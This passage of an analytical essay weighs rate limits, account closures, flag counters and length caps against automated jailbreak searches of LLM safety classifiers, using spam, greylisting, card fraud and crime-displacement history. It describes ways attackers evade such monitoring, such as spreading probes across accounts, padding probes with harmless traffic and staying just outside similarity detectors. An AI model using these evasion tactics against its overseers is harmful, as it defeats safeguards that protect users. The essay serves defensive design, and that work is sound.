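AISI's tests in February 2026 give the clearest prices for a search against strong classifiers. It spent $330 on 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and $210 on about 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, or about 0.05 and 0.03 cents a query respectively. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, but it says repeated flags would probably have gotten standard accounts banned.

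The table extends the earlier estimate of how many accounts the Anthropic search would use up, adding the OpenAI test and a two-hour delay. As before, the operator flags half of all probes, decides to close an account at the tenth flag, and allows 1,000 queries a day. AISI hasn't published the share of its queries that drew flags, so the figures are illustrations, not estimates of either company's defences. At an assumed $1 an account, the number of accounts is also the cost in dollars.

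| Time from tenth flag to closure | Queries per account | Accounts for 660,000 queries | Accounts for 800,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| Two hours | 103 | 6,400 | 7,700 |
| One day | 1,020 | 650 | 780 |

Accounts would cost about twice as much as AISI's fees in the Anthropic test if each were closed after a day, and 100 times as much if each were closed instantly. The number of accounts matters as much as the price. The largest reseller network in Anthropic's February report ran just over 20,000 accounts, so the 650 needed with closure after a day would be a small order, but the 33,000 needed with instant closure would exceed its entire stock. Opening 33,000 accounts would also be easier to notice.

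The benefit of closing accounts quickly depends on how many probes the operator flags. If it flags 5 percent instead of half, instant closure lets each account send 200 queries, and the search against Anthropic's system would take 3,300 accounts instead of 33,000. With a day's delay, it would take 550 accounts. A better monitor and faster closure therefore help much more together than separately.

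Even the cost in the most expensive row may not deter a government or a large company. For a person working alone, $33,000 is a serious obstacle, on top of the months spent developing the method. More expensive accounts could make cost a serious obstacle for more attackers.

### Counting across accounts

AISI recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. The same idea extends across accounts. Suppose an attacker spreads 10,000 similar requests evenly across 1,000 accounts. A counter that triggers at 100 requests per account would never trigger, because each account sends only ten, but a counter that totals similar requests across all accounts would reach 10,000.

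The operator has to decide what connects the accounts. A shared card, phone number or network address is easy to count. Linking accounts by similar requests takes more work, because the system must compare each new request with many earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is unremarkable until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

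Researchers developed this approach for image classifiers before applying it to language models. Someone who can see only a classifier's answers can search for an image it gets wrong by submitting many slightly altered copies of one picture. In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed detecting this search with a stateful defence, which remembers earlier queries. It stored a compact description of each image an account submitted, measured how close each new image was to its nearest neighbours in that history, and treated many near-copies as a sign of a possible attack.

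A detector that keeps a separate history for each account fails if the attacker spreads the copies over several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, therefore compared each image with recent images from all users. But in 2023 Ryan Feng, Ashish Hooda and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted their attacks to such detectors could get past the versions then available. In many of their tests, adapting an attack raised its success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

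But any such detector needs a definition of similarity, and an attacker can try to keep queries just outside it. This may make the search less efficient, but the 2023 results suggest that the extra effort was manageable. Text gives the attacker even more freedom, because two sentences can mean the same thing but share hardly any words. An operator can combine similarity with payment details, timing and network addresses, so that an attacker has to disguise all of them.

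When several accounts clearly belong together, the operator gains most by treating them as one attacker. Alibaba's second pool of accounts survived the ban on its first, and Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time. But waiting to identify the whole group gives the attacker more time.

### When the operator closes the wrong account

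Fraudulent accounts are usually a small minority, so even an accurate detector can close many honest ones. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent. A detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest would close 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 4,975 honest ones. An identity check before closure reduces the harm. If nine in ten of the wrongly flagged users pass it, the service closes about 500 honest accounts. Those who fail may include people who lack suitable documents or won't hand them over.

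Linking accounts to each other also produces errors. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. If an operator blocks those addresses, the households lose access too. Honest developers who copied the same published template may also send nearly identical requests.

Resale makes it harder to tell which customer triggered a flag. Anthropic found one account, opened with a randomly generated e-mail address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Any of them could have triggered its flags. Closing a reseller's account may cut off customers who did nothing harmful, and the one who did can buy access elsewhere. If a stolen key leads to the closure, the key's owner loses service as well as money.

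Counters that add up flags put large customers at particular risk. Anthropic says its classifiers for reasoning extraction have a false positive rate below one in a thousand. If an operator's checks wrongly flagged one in a thousand requests, a company with 200 linked accounts that each sent 500 requests a day would collect 100 false flags daily. A threshold of ten flags for the whole group would close all 200 accounts on the first morning.

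The operator could instead set the threshold as a share of requests flagged, so that a busy customer isn't penalised for volume. But an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless traffic. If half the probes are flagged, mixing each probe with 49 ordinary requests lowers the flagged share to about 1 percent. Resellers can do this at no extra cost, because their other customers already supply the ordinary requests.

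## How far a limit can tighten before it hurts ordinary users

Limits apply to honest users as well as attackers, so how far an operator can tighten them depends on headroom, the ratio of the usage attackers need to the usage honest users need. If attackers need 1,000 requests a day and honest users never need more than ten, the headroom is 100, and even a poorly chosen limit can stop attackers without blocking honest users. If some honest users need 500, the headroom is two, and a small mistake in setting the limit will either let attackers through or lock customers out.

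### A puzzle for every e-mail

Dwork and Naor proposed making a sender's computer solve a puzzle for every e-mail. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, worked out how long the puzzle would have to take to stop spam, and how many messages an honest sender could then send. Theirs is the best-known calculation of how far a limit can tighten before it hurts ordinary users.

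Laurie and Clayton treated spam as a business. A computer, its electricity and its connection cost a spammer at most $1 a day, and someone who ran 100 machines and wanted to earn $100 a day needed another $1 from each, or $2 in total per machine. Spam then sold for about 0.005 cents a message, but they thought puzzles might push the price back up to the 0.1 cents that spammers had once charged. Some advertisers could afford that. If three recipients in 100,000 bought something, each sale would cost $33 in spam, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents a message, a machine must send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. Each puzzle must take 43 seconds to limit a machine to 2,000 messages a day.

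Honest senders' machines sent about 60 messages a day on average, not counting mailing lists. An honest sender with a slow machine could send only about 500 a day, which leaves headroom of about eight times the average. The headroom would seem to be 33 times the average if all machines were equally fast, but spammers would buy fast computers, and even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest.

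Spammers could also hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to reduce spam to 1 percent of legitimate e-mail, or 250 million messages a day. To limit each machine to 250 messages a day, a puzzle would have to take almost six minutes, and the headroom falls to a factor of about four, where they had hoped for many orders of magnitude.

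### Why the spread of use matters more than the average

The average number of messages per customer doesn't determine how many customers a limit blocks. With an average of 60 a day, a limit of 250 would block nobody if every customer sent exactly 60 messages, but it would block one customer in 100 if 99 in 100 sent ten and the other sent 5,010.

Laurie and Clayton had one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, and they removed a few customers with viruses or faulty software. Of the rest, 93.5 percent sent fewer than 60 messages, but a small number sent far more.

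| Limit | Customers who would exceed it |
|---|---|
| 480 messages a day (eight times the average) | 0.62% |
| 240 messages a day (four times the average) | 1.56% |
| 83 messages an hour | 5% |
| 11 messages an hour | 13% |

The stricter daily limit would have blocked about 780 of these customers, including some businesses that depended on e-mail. Doubling it would have spared about three-fifths of them. If the number of blocked customers kept falling at that rate, the provider would have had to allow about 1,900 messages a day to block only one customer in a thousand. Spam becomes profitable at 2,000 messages a day, so the provider would have had almost no room to raise the limit further for its busiest customers.

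Hourly limits hurt ordinary customers more than daily limits do, because people send mail in bursts while a spammer's machine runs all night. Spreading 250 messages evenly over a day gives about 11 an hour, and a limit at that level would have affected eight times as many customers as the daily one. A token bucket avoids much of this harm. If the bucket holds 250 tokens, one per message, and refills at 250 a day, an honest customer can send a whole day's mail at once. A spammer who keeps going for 30 days can send 250 messages beyond the usual 7,500, or about 3 percent more.

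Seltzer (2004), in *Rate Limiting as an Anti-Spam Tool*, urged internet providers to limit their customers' outgoing mail anyway. He predicted that these limits would leave "99-something percent" of users unaffected and cause "extreme rage among the others". Laurie and Clayton's figures roughly support his prediction for daily limits, but not for hourly ones.

### Charging known senders less

One way to tighten a limit with less harm to ordinary users is to vary it by sender. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed basing the difficulty of the puzzle each sender must solve on that sender's record. New senders get hard puzzles, which become easy after a run of clean messages. As soon as a filter detects spam, the sender's next several messages require hard puzzles again.

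In one set of simulations, senders had to solve a puzzle for each message, which took ten seconds if it was easy and 350 if it was hard. Each time the filter flagged a message, the sender's next ten puzzles were hard. With a filter that never made mistakes, an honest sender would average ten seconds a message. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest messages, the average rose to about 42 seconds, because each mistake slowed ten other messages. A spammer spent almost the full 350 seconds a message when the filter caught 98 percent of the spam, and still close to that when it caught only 60 percent.

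At 42 seconds a message, an honest machine can send about 2,000 messages a day, compared with 250 if everyone has to solve the hard puzzle. Headroom against hijacked machines rises from about four to 34. By the earlier extrapolation, the scheme would block about one customer in a thousand instead of 16 in a thousand.

Laurie and Clayton had already considered combining puzzles with lists of trusted senders, and expected such hybrids to be "very complex and, we believe, very fragile". Liu and Camp's scheme is fragile in at least one way, because it assumes that the filter reacts at once. Suppose a spammer hijacks a machine whose owner has a good record, and detection takes two days, as in Goodman and Rounthwaite's example. At ten seconds a puzzle, the machine can send about 17,000 spam messages before the puzzles get harder. If everyone had to solve the hard puzzle, it could send only about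 500 in those two days.

The scheme also relies on accuracy figures from companies that sell spam filters. A provider with a filter that good could discard most spam, although the puzzles would still make the spam it missed take a lot of computation to send. Liu and Camp also assumed that everyone would adopt the system, but nobody did. A follow-up, *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* (Camp and Liu, 2007), argued that websites already used a form of proof of work in their tests to tell people from machines.

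### Puzzles for web scrapers

Proof of work returned in January 2025 with Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before showing a page. It protects websites from automated scraping, much of it by AI companies. Its creator, Xe Iaso, says in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that it follows the basic idea of hashcash. Sites that adopted it include the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive.

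The default puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes to solve, and the solution gives a visitor access for a week. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated how long a scraper would need to solve one puzzle for each of 11,508 protected sites, assuming one site for every user who had starred the project on GitHub. A small cloud computer that Google provides free could do this in about six minutes.

Ordinary visitors are at a much greater disadvantage than the factor of four Laurie and Clayton allowed for. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) estimates that a scraper's own program computes hashes about 100 times as fast as a browser. The table uses these rough speeds, and its last row is calculated from them.

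| Zeros the hash must start with | Scraper's program | Visitor's browser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (default) | 0.0013 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

A site that wanted to delay scrapers by a third of a second would therefore make its readers wait half a minute, or longer on phones. A scraper also needs to solve only one puzzle per site per week, however many pages it copies. Zakaria calls the puzzle a "regressive tax" and estimates that every million puzzles solved per day waste 23 person-years each year.

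In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent 12 automated tools to websites they had set up with various defences. Anubis kept out simple scrapers, but some AI agents that control a real browser got past every defence. Anubis also gave Codeberg, a code-hosting site, months of relief before Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. The puzzles take almost no computation, so the relief probably came from blocking scrapers that couldn't run them at all.

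The week's access works as a simple reputation system, and it has had the kind of flaws Laurie and Clayton feared. Ormandy found that he could reuse one solution to get a new pass the next day, though the maintainer fixed this within minutes of his report. Iaso also accepted that scrapers could skip the puzzle by not claiming to be browsers, because few of them skipped it this way.

Duke Libraries uses Anubis on its digital collections, and some readers can't get in at all. The library advises them to turn on cookies and JavaScript or change browsers. If that fails, they can fill in a form, and staff usually reply within five business days. For licensed material, the library temporarily blocks any account that downloads more than 500 megabytes in 30 minutes. At 5 megabytes an article, that is 100 articles in half an hour, so the limit probably affects few readers.

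None of these sources measures how many readers gave up or how much scraping fell. But the arithmetic supports Laurie and Clayton's objection to a uniform puzzle more strongly now than it did with their figures, because the gap in computing speed has grown from a factor of four to about 100.

### How much people send to language models

Rate limits and length caps avoid the hardware problem because they don't depend on the speed of anyone's computer, but the problem of uneven use remains.

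Most chatbot prompts are short. *Denoising Surface* (2026) reports a median prompt length of 42 tokens, or about 30 words, in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Conversations tend to be short too. *ServeGen* (2025) examined almost two million requests sent to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 over 12 hours and identified less than 10 percent as part of a multi-turn conversation. Those conversations averaged 3.3 requests each.

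Some users send very long inputs. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), inputs range from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, and some are longer. Long documents account for part of this range. *Local-Splitter* (2026) uses prompts of 10,000 to 40,000 tokens to represent a system that looks up passages in documents before answering.

Coding agents need even more room. According to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), an agent's conversation starts with tens of thousands of tokens and then grows by a few hundred at a time, so a tight cap would stop many agents at the first message. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured the context that agents used on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Averages ranged from 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, depending on the model and agent, and the largest contexts reached 146,000 to 166,000.

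Agents also make it harder to infer anything from the number of requests. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 traffic, describes how one user request can start a long series of model calls without further human input. In *TraceLab* (2026), a coding session averaged more than nine user requests, each of which took the agent about eight steps, for a total of more than 70. One session in a hundred had at least 137 user requests, or about 1,100 steps at the same rate. One programmer at work may now generate 1,000 model calls, whereas a home computer that sent 1,000 e-mails a day in 2004 had probably been hijacked.

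### Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft tried a very tight limit in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Long conversations had confused the model, and some users got rude or irrelevant replies, so Microsoft capped chats at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

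Many users objected to the cap, even though these figures made it look nearly harmless. The Bing team's *The new Bing and Edge* (2023), posted four days later, acknowledged that many people wanted longer conversations back and described the original problem as a handful of cases.

Microsoft may have underestimated the harm by counting affected conversations instead of affected people. If 1 percent of conversations exceed a cap and long conversations occur at random, a user who has 100 conversations in a month has a 63 percent chance of hitting the cap at least once. Long conversations probably actually cluster among a few enthusiasts, who would hit the cap repeatedly.

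The cap was also tighter than the problem required. Search Engine Journal reported that trouble appeared in conversations of 15 or more questions, so a cap of 14 turns might have been enough. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that Microsoft began loosening the cap almost at once, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported that it rose to ten turns on 8 March. By mid-March the cap was 20, and on 1 June it reached 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023). By then it was well above the length at which trouble had started, so Microsoft can't have been relying on the cap alone. In April 2024, Microsoft dropped both limits for business customers who paid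 for its Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2024).

Microsoft introduced the Bing cap to control its model's behaviour, not to stop attackers, but an operator who wanted to stop gradual jailbreaks would face the same complaints. Limits for software customers are now much looser. Anthropic allows some organisations 4,000 requests a minute, a rate that would use up Bing's original daily allowance for one person in less than a second.

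### Headroom for a length cap

The table compares the length legitimate users need with the length of two attacks described earlier, a many-shot prompt of about 70,000 tokens and a ten-example prompt of about 2,700 tokens. Where the headroom is below one, any cap low enough to stop the attack would also block the legitimate use.

| Legitimate use | Tokens needed | Headroom against 70,000 tokens | Headroom against 2,700 tokens |
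|---|---|---|---|
| Median chatbot prompt | 42 | 1,700 | 64 |
| Long chat message | 4,000 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Answering from documents | 40,000 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Average context on a hard coding task | 80,000 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Largest context on a hard coding task | 166,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The first row gives the median, which half of all prompts exceed, so it would mislead an operator just as the average of 60 e-mails would. A chat product can cap messages at 4,000 tokens and still be comfortably below the length of the longest many-shot prompts, but a service for coding agents has no such margin. A cap that allows long chat messages would not stop the ten-example attack.

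Output caps can tighten further before they hurt ordinary users. *FineServe* (2026) found that most answers were under 300 tokens whatever the task, so a cap of 1,000 would rarely cut an answer short. But an attacker whose answer stops at 1,000 tokens can usually ask the model to continue.

### Headroom for a cap on flagged requests

A count of flags can leave far more headroom than a count of requests because most honest requests never draw a flag. Suppose an attacker sends *N* requests in a period and a share *f* of them draws flags, while an honest user sends *n* requests and a share *p* draws false flags. The headroom for a cap on flags is

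*Nf* / *np* = (*N*/*n*) × (*f*/*p*).

The first factor is the headroom for an ordinary rate limit, and the second is the improvement from counting only flagged requests. For example, an attacker might send 1,000 probes a day, half of them flagged, while an honest user sends 50 requests a day, with a false-flag rate of one in a thousand.

| What the operator counts | Attacker, per day | Honest user, per day | Headroom |
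|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Flags | 500 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

This attacker would reach a cap of ten flags a day after about 20 probes, while the honest user would average one false flag every 20 days. These rates are illustrative. The filter accuracy that Liu and Camp took from spam vendors (98 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms) would multiply headroom by 98 instead of 500.

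A low false-flag rate is essential for agents. A coding session might make 1,100 model calls under a cap of ten flags. At one false flag per thousand calls, an honest programmer would expect about one flag, and the chance of reaching ten is roughly one in four million. At ten false flags per thousand calls, the programmer would expect 11, and about two-thirds of such sessions would reach the cap.

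Some users get more false flags than others. A company's security tester or a biology teacher may send many requests that resemble an attack. If an operator flags 5 percent of a tester's requests, *f*/*p* is only ten. At 50 requests a day, the tester would collect ten flags in four days, and a counter that never resets would then close the account. An operator that checks only its average false-flag rate would overlook these users, just as one that looked only at the average of 60 e-mails would overlook the customers who sent 500.

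Liu and Camp's idea fits this case better than a single threshold. An operator could slow an account's next ten requests after each flag instead of closing the account after the tenth flag. With one false flag per thousand requests, about 1 percent of an honest user's requests would be slowed, compared with about 99.9 percent for an attacker flagged on half of requests. Users who often need sensitive answers could prove their identity to get a higher threshold, as some access programmes already allow. The scheme would still be vulnerable to attackers who steal a trusted account.

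This headroom disappears if the attacker finds a prompt that is flagged no more often than honest requests. The ratio *f*/*p* is then one, and counting flags is no better than counting requests.

### A customer-service bot and a general assistant

The operator of a narrow bot can set much tighter limits because it knows what its customers need. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot accepts at most 500 tokens per message and most customers use fewer than 100. That cap would block a 2,700-token attack sent in one message and leave most customers more than five times the space they use. The dealer could also limit replies to 300 tokens and conversations to 20 turns without frustrating many customers.

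Flags are also more reliable for a car dealer's bot. A question about explosives is almost always suspicious there, while a general assistant also gets such questions from chemistry students and novelists. However, visitors to a dealer's website rarely have accounts, so the bot has to count flags by network address or browser, which an attacker can easily change. These limits also wouldn't have stopped the person who got the Chevrolet chatbot to offer a Tahoe for a dollar, because that took only a few short messages.

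If a general assistant has one cap for everybody, it must be high enough for coding agents, so an attacker in the chat window gets 166,000 tokens that few people typing there need. The provider could instead give each product its own limits, with short messages in the free chat service and long contexts for coding customers. But attackers would then sign up for the coding product, so separate limits help only if that product is harder to join or the provider watches it more closely.

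## Whether past controls reduced abuse or moved it

When an attacker switches from a chat product to a coding product to escape the first product's limits, those limits have moved the abuse without reducing it. E-mail providers, banks and police forces have dealt with this problem for decades, and sometimes have figures on whether abuse fell overall or moved elsewhere.

### Limits on sending addresses

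Mail providers limited the number of messages they would accept from each IP address. *Clustered Email Environments* (2014), a paper by the spam-filter vendor Cloudmark, describes two ways spammers got round these limits. In a "snowshoe" attack, they spread a campaign over so many addresses that none reached its limit. In a "hailstorm" attack, all the addresses sent at once and stopped before the filters had learned to recognise the campaign. Hundreds of thousands of messages could arrive within a few minutes.

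Cloudmark responded at one large provider by counting messages per range of addresses (typically 256 of them), pooling the counts from more than 50 mail servers, and applying limits over three periods. The example limits are 250 messages in five minutes, 1,000 in an hour and 10,000 in a day. If those limits applied to each range, a hailstorm attack of 100,000 messages in five minutes would need 400 ranges, or about 102,000 addresses. Large address ranges were extremely easy to get in many parts of the world, according to the paper. Cloudmark reports that over 95 percent less spam got through than in earlier, similar attacks. That is a seller's figure for one customer, and it doesn't show whether the spammers sent the same messages to other providers.

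The shorter periods matter because a count over a longer period can miss a burst entirely. In *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies*, Serjantov and Clayton examined mail that reached Demon Internet, a large British provider, in 2005. One network sent 9,948 messages in a single day, all of them spam. During two weeks soon afterwards, it sent only 40 spam messages and 34 legitimate ones.

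Blocking whole networks would have either stopped very little spam or lost a lot of legitimate mail. About 37 million spam messages reached Demon during that fortnight. Blocking 14 networks that sent almost nothing but spam would have stopped 21,945 of them, less than a tenth of a percent, and lost 165 legitimate messages. Blocking the 100 networks that sent the most spam would have stopped about three-quarters of it, but also half a million legitimate messages a day, more than a third of the total.

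Internet providers had more success with an outright block, which required no counting. Mail servers pass messages to each other through a channel called port 25. Home users rarely need it because they reach their provider's mail server through a different port. Many providers therefore closed port 25 to home connections, so hijacked home computers could no longer send spam directly. Spamhaus (2024), which publishes lists of spam sources, calls this highly successful. Hijacking more computers on the same network doesn't help a spammer, because the block applies to all of them. But spammers can still use stolen passwords to send mail from other people's accounts, and Spamhaus recommends the same per-account limits for this problem as it did 12 years earlier.

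### How long greylisting kept working

A mail server that uses greylisting replies with a temporary error when it gets a message from an address it doesn't know. Ordinary mail software waits and tries again, and the server then accepts the message. Much spam software sent each message only once, so the server never accepted it. OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting* reported that the method generally cut mail sessions by 50 to 65 percent at sites that included the University of Alberta.

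Spammers could defeat greylisting by sending every message again. Davis (2006), in *Re: Postgrey experiment at VGER*, quotes a December 2006 prediction by Matti Aarnio, who helped run the Linux kernel's mailing lists, that most spammers would do this within 200 days. Aarnio hoped for perhaps three months of relief. Davis also quotes another subscriber, who asked why anyone should install a check that would soon be useless.

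Greylisting kept working for much longer than that. In *Greylisting Still Works*, Levine examined the logs of a mail server that had used it for close to a decade. In one week, 12,121 of the 24,533 machines that received the temporary error (49 percent) never retried. Over a year, 294,812 of 431,804 (68 percent) never did. Levine attributed the lower weekly share to the shutdown of several botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that hadn't retried.

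Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested greylisting on spam programs in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. In 2015 they ran 11 samples from four families of malicious software that had sent more than 70 percent of the world's spam the year before. Greylisting stopped three of the families, which accounted for over 43 percent of the world's spam. The fourth, Kelihos, got through. It waited at least 300 seconds before trying again, even when the researchers set the server's delay to five seconds. Popular greylisting software uses a 300-second delay by default, so Kelihos's developers probably designed it with that in mind.

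A longer delay would have hurt honest senders more than Kelihos. With the delay raised to six hours, AOL's mail service gave up after 32 minutes, while Kelihos was still retrying about a day later and delivered its spam. The delay therefore had no headroom, in the sense used for rate limits. Nolisting, a related trick that lists a dead mail server ahead of the working one, stopped Kelihos but none of the other three families. So each of the four families had adapted to exactly one of these two obstacles.

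Many spammers went a long time without retrying rejected messages, though this was an easy way past greylisting, probably because sending to a new address was more profitable as long as enough servers accepted mail the first time. If so, greylisting protected the sites that used it but left the spammers' total output much the same. Pagani and colleagues couldn't measure how many servers used it, and spam still made up 60 percent of all e-mail in 2014.

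### Bought labour and stolen identities

Goodman and Rounthwaite assumed American wages when they put the cost of solving a sign-up puzzle at 2 cents, or $20 per million messages. Firms soon began selling solutions produced by workers in poorer countries, and by 2010 the retail price had fallen as low as $1,000 per million puzzles, according to a study by Marti Motoyama and colleagues. At that price, a tenth of a cent per account, the spammer's cost falls from $20 to $1 per million messages. The puzzles still worked as designed, since software couldn't solve them reliably, but spammers could now buy human solutions in bulk.

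Raising the price may not help if the attacker can make someone else pay it. A spammer on EarthLink, a paid service, opened accounts under 343 stolen identities and sent almost one billion messages. At $20 an account, a typical monthly fee then, the accounts would have cost $6,860, or about $7 per million messages. That is already cheap, and when the identity is stolen, the bill may go to the victim.

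### Pressure on the banks

Most people who buy drugs or software advertised through spam pay by card, and sellers need a merchant account with a bank to accept cards. Around 2011, American researchers made hundreds of test purchases from 40 businesses that sold counterfeit drugs, pirated software and fake antivirus programs. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that just 12 banks handled most of the payments.

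Companies whose brands the sellers used took these records to Visa, which could fine the banks. Long-used merchant accounts generally stopped being used within a month of a complaint. One software company pursued every account so quickly that it nearly shut down the trade in pirated brand-name software, including other companies' products.

Drug sellers suffered too. The manager of one sales programme wrote on a Russian-language forum that, from November 2011, sellers were fined $25,000 for every website that offered brands such as Viagra. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, estimated in a comment below the article that these programmes kept 10 to 20 percent of their sales as net revenue. At that rate, a seller would need $125,000 to $250,000 in sales to cover one fine.

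The sellers adapted, but most of what they tried drove away customers, whereas a spammer loses far less by switching to a new IP address. Some sellers asked for a photo ID to keep out the researchers' test purchases, and one marketer complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero. Others replaced brand names with generic ones that fewer buyers recognised. Some tried other forms of payment, such as bank transfers and Bitcoin, but according to Savage, sales then fell by a factor of about ten because American buyers didn't want to use them.

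Savage also said that two groups would put up with an unfamiliar way to pay. These were people seeking addictive drugs such as oxycodone and victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays. Pressure on card payments does little about either. No one measured how much the complaints reduced spam, either. Several botnets shut down in the same period, and some payments may have failed because sellers had recognised the researchers. But the evidence that these businesses lost money is strong, since much of it comes from their own complaints.

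### Password guessing

Many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords. This helps protect against an attacker who wants a particular account, but one who would settle for any account can try a common password on all of them, a method called password spraying. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 accounts and locks each one at the fifth wrong guess in an hour. An attacker can make four guesses at each account, or 400,000 guesses an hour, without locking anybody out. If one user in a thousand has chosen the most common password, trying it on every account opens 100 of them.

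The lockout reduced harm for people with uncommon passwords but moved the danger to people with common ones, whom it hardly protects. In November 2023 a Russian state-backed group broke into Microsoft by password spraying, which means trying common passwords across accounts. It made only a few guesses per account and sent them through many household internet connections, so counting guesses per account or per address revealed little. The group got into an old test account that had no second login step, such as a code from a phone, and then read some senior executives' e-mail.

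### Card guessing and chip cards

Shopping sites had a similar problem with card details. A thief who has only a card number may also need its expiry date, which has about 60 possible values, and its three-digit security code, which has 1,000. Because some sites asked for the date but not the code, a thief could find the date first and then the code, in at most 1,060 guesses instead of 60,000. Each site limited only the wrong guesses made on that site, so a thief allowed ten guesses per site could make all 1,060 by using 106 sites.

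Mohammed Aamir Ali and colleagues at Newcastle University showed in 2016 that a thief could get around websites' limits on wrong guesses of a Visa card's details by spreading the guesses across many sites. The attack failed with Mastercard, whose network added up the attempts from all sites and detected it after fewer than ten. Switching sites didn't help because every guess was for the same card and counted toward the same total.

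Chip cards are the clearest case of a control that moved fraud, because the British card industry published its losses every year. Britain completed its switch from signatures to chips and PINs in 2006. The table gives losses on British cards in millions of pounds.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, telephone and mail-order purchases | 151 | 328 | 221 | 432 |
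| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 | 37 |
| Lost, stolen and intercepted cards, and identity theft | 224 | 112 | 84 | 149 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 341 | 618 |

By 2008, losses in the third row had halved, but fraud on remote purchases, where nobody checks the chip, had more than doubled. Counterfeiting had also risen, because thieves copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that hadn't adopted chips. On the 2008 figures, the change seemed only to have moved fraud and increased the total. In 2011 the total was a third below its starting point, but in 2016 it was higher than in any earlier year in the table.

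The figures for these years don't isolate the effect of the chip. Online shopping was growing quickly and would have attracted thieves anyway, and banks were also improving their checks on remote purchases. Card spending roughly doubled over the period, so losses per £100 spent fell from about 14 pence to about 8 pence. The most reliable result is that counterfeiting fell by more than two-thirds and stayed down once foreign shops and cash machines also began to read chips.

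### What attackers could not cheaply replace

The controls on spam differed most in what they forced a spammer to replace. These are rough prices from around 2010.

| What the spammer lost | Price or delay of a replacement |
|---|---|
| Website name | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Hijacked computer | 0.5 to 1 cent in Asia, about 20 cents in Western countries |
| Solved sign-up puzzle | 0.1 cents |
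| Merchant account | Days or weeks of paperwork, and the payment processor may keep some of the money |

A spammer could buy the first three in advance and by the thousand. A merchant account required a bank's approval, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. In an earlier round of the researchers' purchases, three banks handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods. Stealing a merchant account would have been of little use, because the customers' money would have gone to the account's owner.

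Most of the controls that lasted depended on something attackers could neither easily steal nor replace with many copies, such as a merchant account or the single card number in Mastercard's count. Greylisting is an exception. Any spammer could have retried, but greylisting lasted because many didn't bother. An operator can't count on that, because it may end as soon as one popular tool adds retries.

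A bottleneck can also disappear when a substitute becomes available. Pill sellers depended on card payments because their customers knew no other way to pay. Ransomware gangs could demand cryptocurrency, so the same pressure on banks gave much less protection against them.

### How often ordinary crime moves

Criminologists have asked for decades whether measures such as locks and police patrols prevent crime or displace it, meaning that they move it elsewhere. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular offence harder or riskier without trying to change the offender. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations allowed some check for side effects, and these contained 574 checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each check was consistent with displacement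 or with the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets the measure didn't protect.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, proposed two reasons why the benefits of crime control might spread. Offenders may not know how far the extra risk extends, and they may wrongly conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort.

Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the checks by what the offenders might have changed.

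| Possible change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, crime was about as likely to fall among unprotected targets as to move to them. Displacement to nearby areas was smaller on average than the original reduction in 13 studies that had enough data to compare the two. This is good evidence that crime doesn't always move.

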